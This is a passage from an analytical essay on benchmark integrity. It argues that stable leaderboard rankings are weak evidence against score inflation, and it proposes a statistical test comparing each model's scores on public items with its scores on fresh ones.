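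The updates were smaller than the plan suggests. The first added 90 questions to the existing 910, and the second replaced 132 of the 1,000, so about 91 percent of the questions in the first new version and 87 percent in the second were carried over. Suppose a model's score is inflated by five points on the old questions and accurate on the new ones. If all questions count equally, replacing 132 of them lowers its total score by about 0.7 points, which would rarely change its rank except in a near tie.

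The high correlation is also compatible with a fairly large change at the top. White and colleagues tested 40 models, ranging from small open models to the best commercial ones. If one of them climbed from sixth place to first, the correlation would still be above 0.997. LiveBench has since grown, and *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence needed for state-of-the-art claims, collected results for 58 models. With that many models, even a climb from tenth to first would leave the correlation at 0.997.

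The scores are more informative than the ranks. The models' average score fell by about 1.2 percent between the first and third versions, and White and colleagues take this as a sign that the benchmark is getting harder. They are probably right, because they replace the oldest and easiest tasks first. At most 222 questions were new, so if all questions count equally, an overall fall of 1.2 points means that models scored roughly five points lower on the new questions than on the rest or on the questions they replaced. Overfitting to the old questions could also cause a fall of that size, and the two explanations can't be told apart from the average or the ranking.

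LiveBench's design would allow a better check, in which the maintainers could compare scores on a single batch of questions between models released before the batch existed and newer models tested after it became public. One month's questions are too few, because a score near 50 percent on 132 questions has a standard error of more than four points. Six months of questions would reduce the standard error to less than two points.

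### Saturated benchmarks

If the best models on a benchmark have nearly equal scores, their order should change often on fresh questions. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined how common this is across 60 language-model benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone has reached. Their index compares the difference between first and fifth place with its standard error:

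index = exp(−R²), where R = (first score − fifth score) / standard error.

An index near 1 means the top five are practically tied. Akhtar and colleagues found an index of at least 0.7 on 29 of the 60 benchmarks and at least 0.9 on 14 of them.

These figures depend heavily on how the researchers calculated the standard error. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results, they replaced the number of questions with its square root, so a benchmark with 1,000 questions counts as if it had about 32. If its top five models score between 89 and 91 percent, the index is 0.93, or "very high" saturation. With all 1,000 questions in the formula, the index is 0.11, which the researchers would call low.

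Akhtar and colleagues checked how much this choice mattered by using the full number of questions. The order of the 60 benchmarks stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18 percent of benchmarks remained in the same category. The underlying values had again changed substantially despite the high rank correlation.

The study also compared public and private benchmarks and found no meaningful difference in saturation. It concludes that hiding the test data does not seem to prevent saturation, and advises maintainers not to rely on private test sets alone. The advice is reasonable, but the comparison supports it only weakly because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. The share of saturated benchmarks in a group of four has a standard error of up to 25 percentage points, so the study could have missed a considerable slowing effect from private test sets.

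Saturation is also different from a loss of integrity. Models may be tied at the top because they have all mastered the task, or because they have all trained on the answers. Clear gaps between the leaders may also come from overfitting. The study used single snapshots of leaderboards, so it does not show how ranks or scores changed from month to month.

On a saturated benchmark, a very stable ranking among the top models mainly shows that nobody has tested them on new questions. If five models were equally good, a test with new questions would be equally likely to rank them in any of 120 possible orders, so it would produce the same order as before less than 1 percent of the time.

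### How much should stability change anyone's mind?

The value of a piece of evidence depends on how much more likely it is under one explanation than under the other. Suppose a maintainer is 80 percent confident that a benchmark is sound. Ranks would stay stable from one month to the next with a probability of 0.95 if it is, and of 0.85 if it isn't, since most kinds of inflation leave the order alone. These numbers are only illustrative. After seeing a stable ranking, the maintainer's confidence should be

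(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.85) = 0.817,

or about 82 percent. The month of stability has added less than two percentage points.

A year of stable rankings on an unchanged test provides little more evidence than a month does. Twelve stable months would raise confidence to about 94 percent if each month were independent evidence, but the same models answer the same questions every time. If the first month's ranking didn't reveal the inflation, the next eleven probably won't either.

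A test that would usually fail if scores were inflated is much more valuable than stable rankings. Suppose a test of score gaps raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time and catches inflation of a stated size 80 percent of the time. The table compares the two kinds of evidence, each starting from 80 percent confidence.

| Evidence | Probability of a good result if the benchmark is sound | Probability of a good result if it is not | Confidence after a good result | Confidence after a bad result |
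|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable monthly ranks | 0.95 | 0.85 | 82% | 57% |
| No significant score gap | 0.95 | 0.20 | 95% | 20% |

The 57 percent figure is based on the assumption that ranks on a sound benchmark change in only one month out of twenty. Ranks change much more often in a field with close competitors and frequent releases, which would make a reshuffled ranking even weaker evidence of a problem.

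### A more telling test

A better check tests the models that have entered since the previous check, because their developers, unlike those of a model frozen a year ago, could have used the published scores for tuning. The maintainer runs the new models and a few untuned reference models on items that have never contributed to a score, then compares each model's result with its public score.

The average excess gap of all the new entrants is the most useful number to report first, because it can reveal inflation that every developer shares. If e new entrants and m reference models differ from one another on a share d of the items, its standard error is

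√( (d/2)(1/e + 1/m)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of public and fresh items. On the hypothetical leaderboard, with 40 new entrants, five reference models, 1,000 public items, 1,600 fresh ones and a d of 15 percent, the standard error is 0.52 points. The test would then detect an average inflation of 1.3 points four times out of five. With ten reference models, it would detect one point. These figures are somewhat optimistic if the new models resemble one another more than they resemble the reference models, since their errors would then partly coincide.

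An average can hide one badly inflated score among 39 that aren't inflated, so the maintainer should also list each entrant's excess gap. After correction for 40 tests, this comparison reliably detects only gaps of about 4.7 points or more.

A leaderboard can show ranks beside these figures if it also explains how much ranks are expected to differ by chance. If the entrants' true accuracies have a standard deviation of five points, the Spearman correlation between public and fresh scores should be about 0.97 without any inflation. A much lower value would suggest that scores are inflated unequally or that the two sets emphasise different topics.

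The maintainer could then publish a statement such as "The 40 models submitted since June scored 0.4 points higher on public items than expected, and this test would probably have detected an average inflation of 1.3 points." Readers could judge from this how much inflation might remain, which they cannot do from an unchanged top ten.
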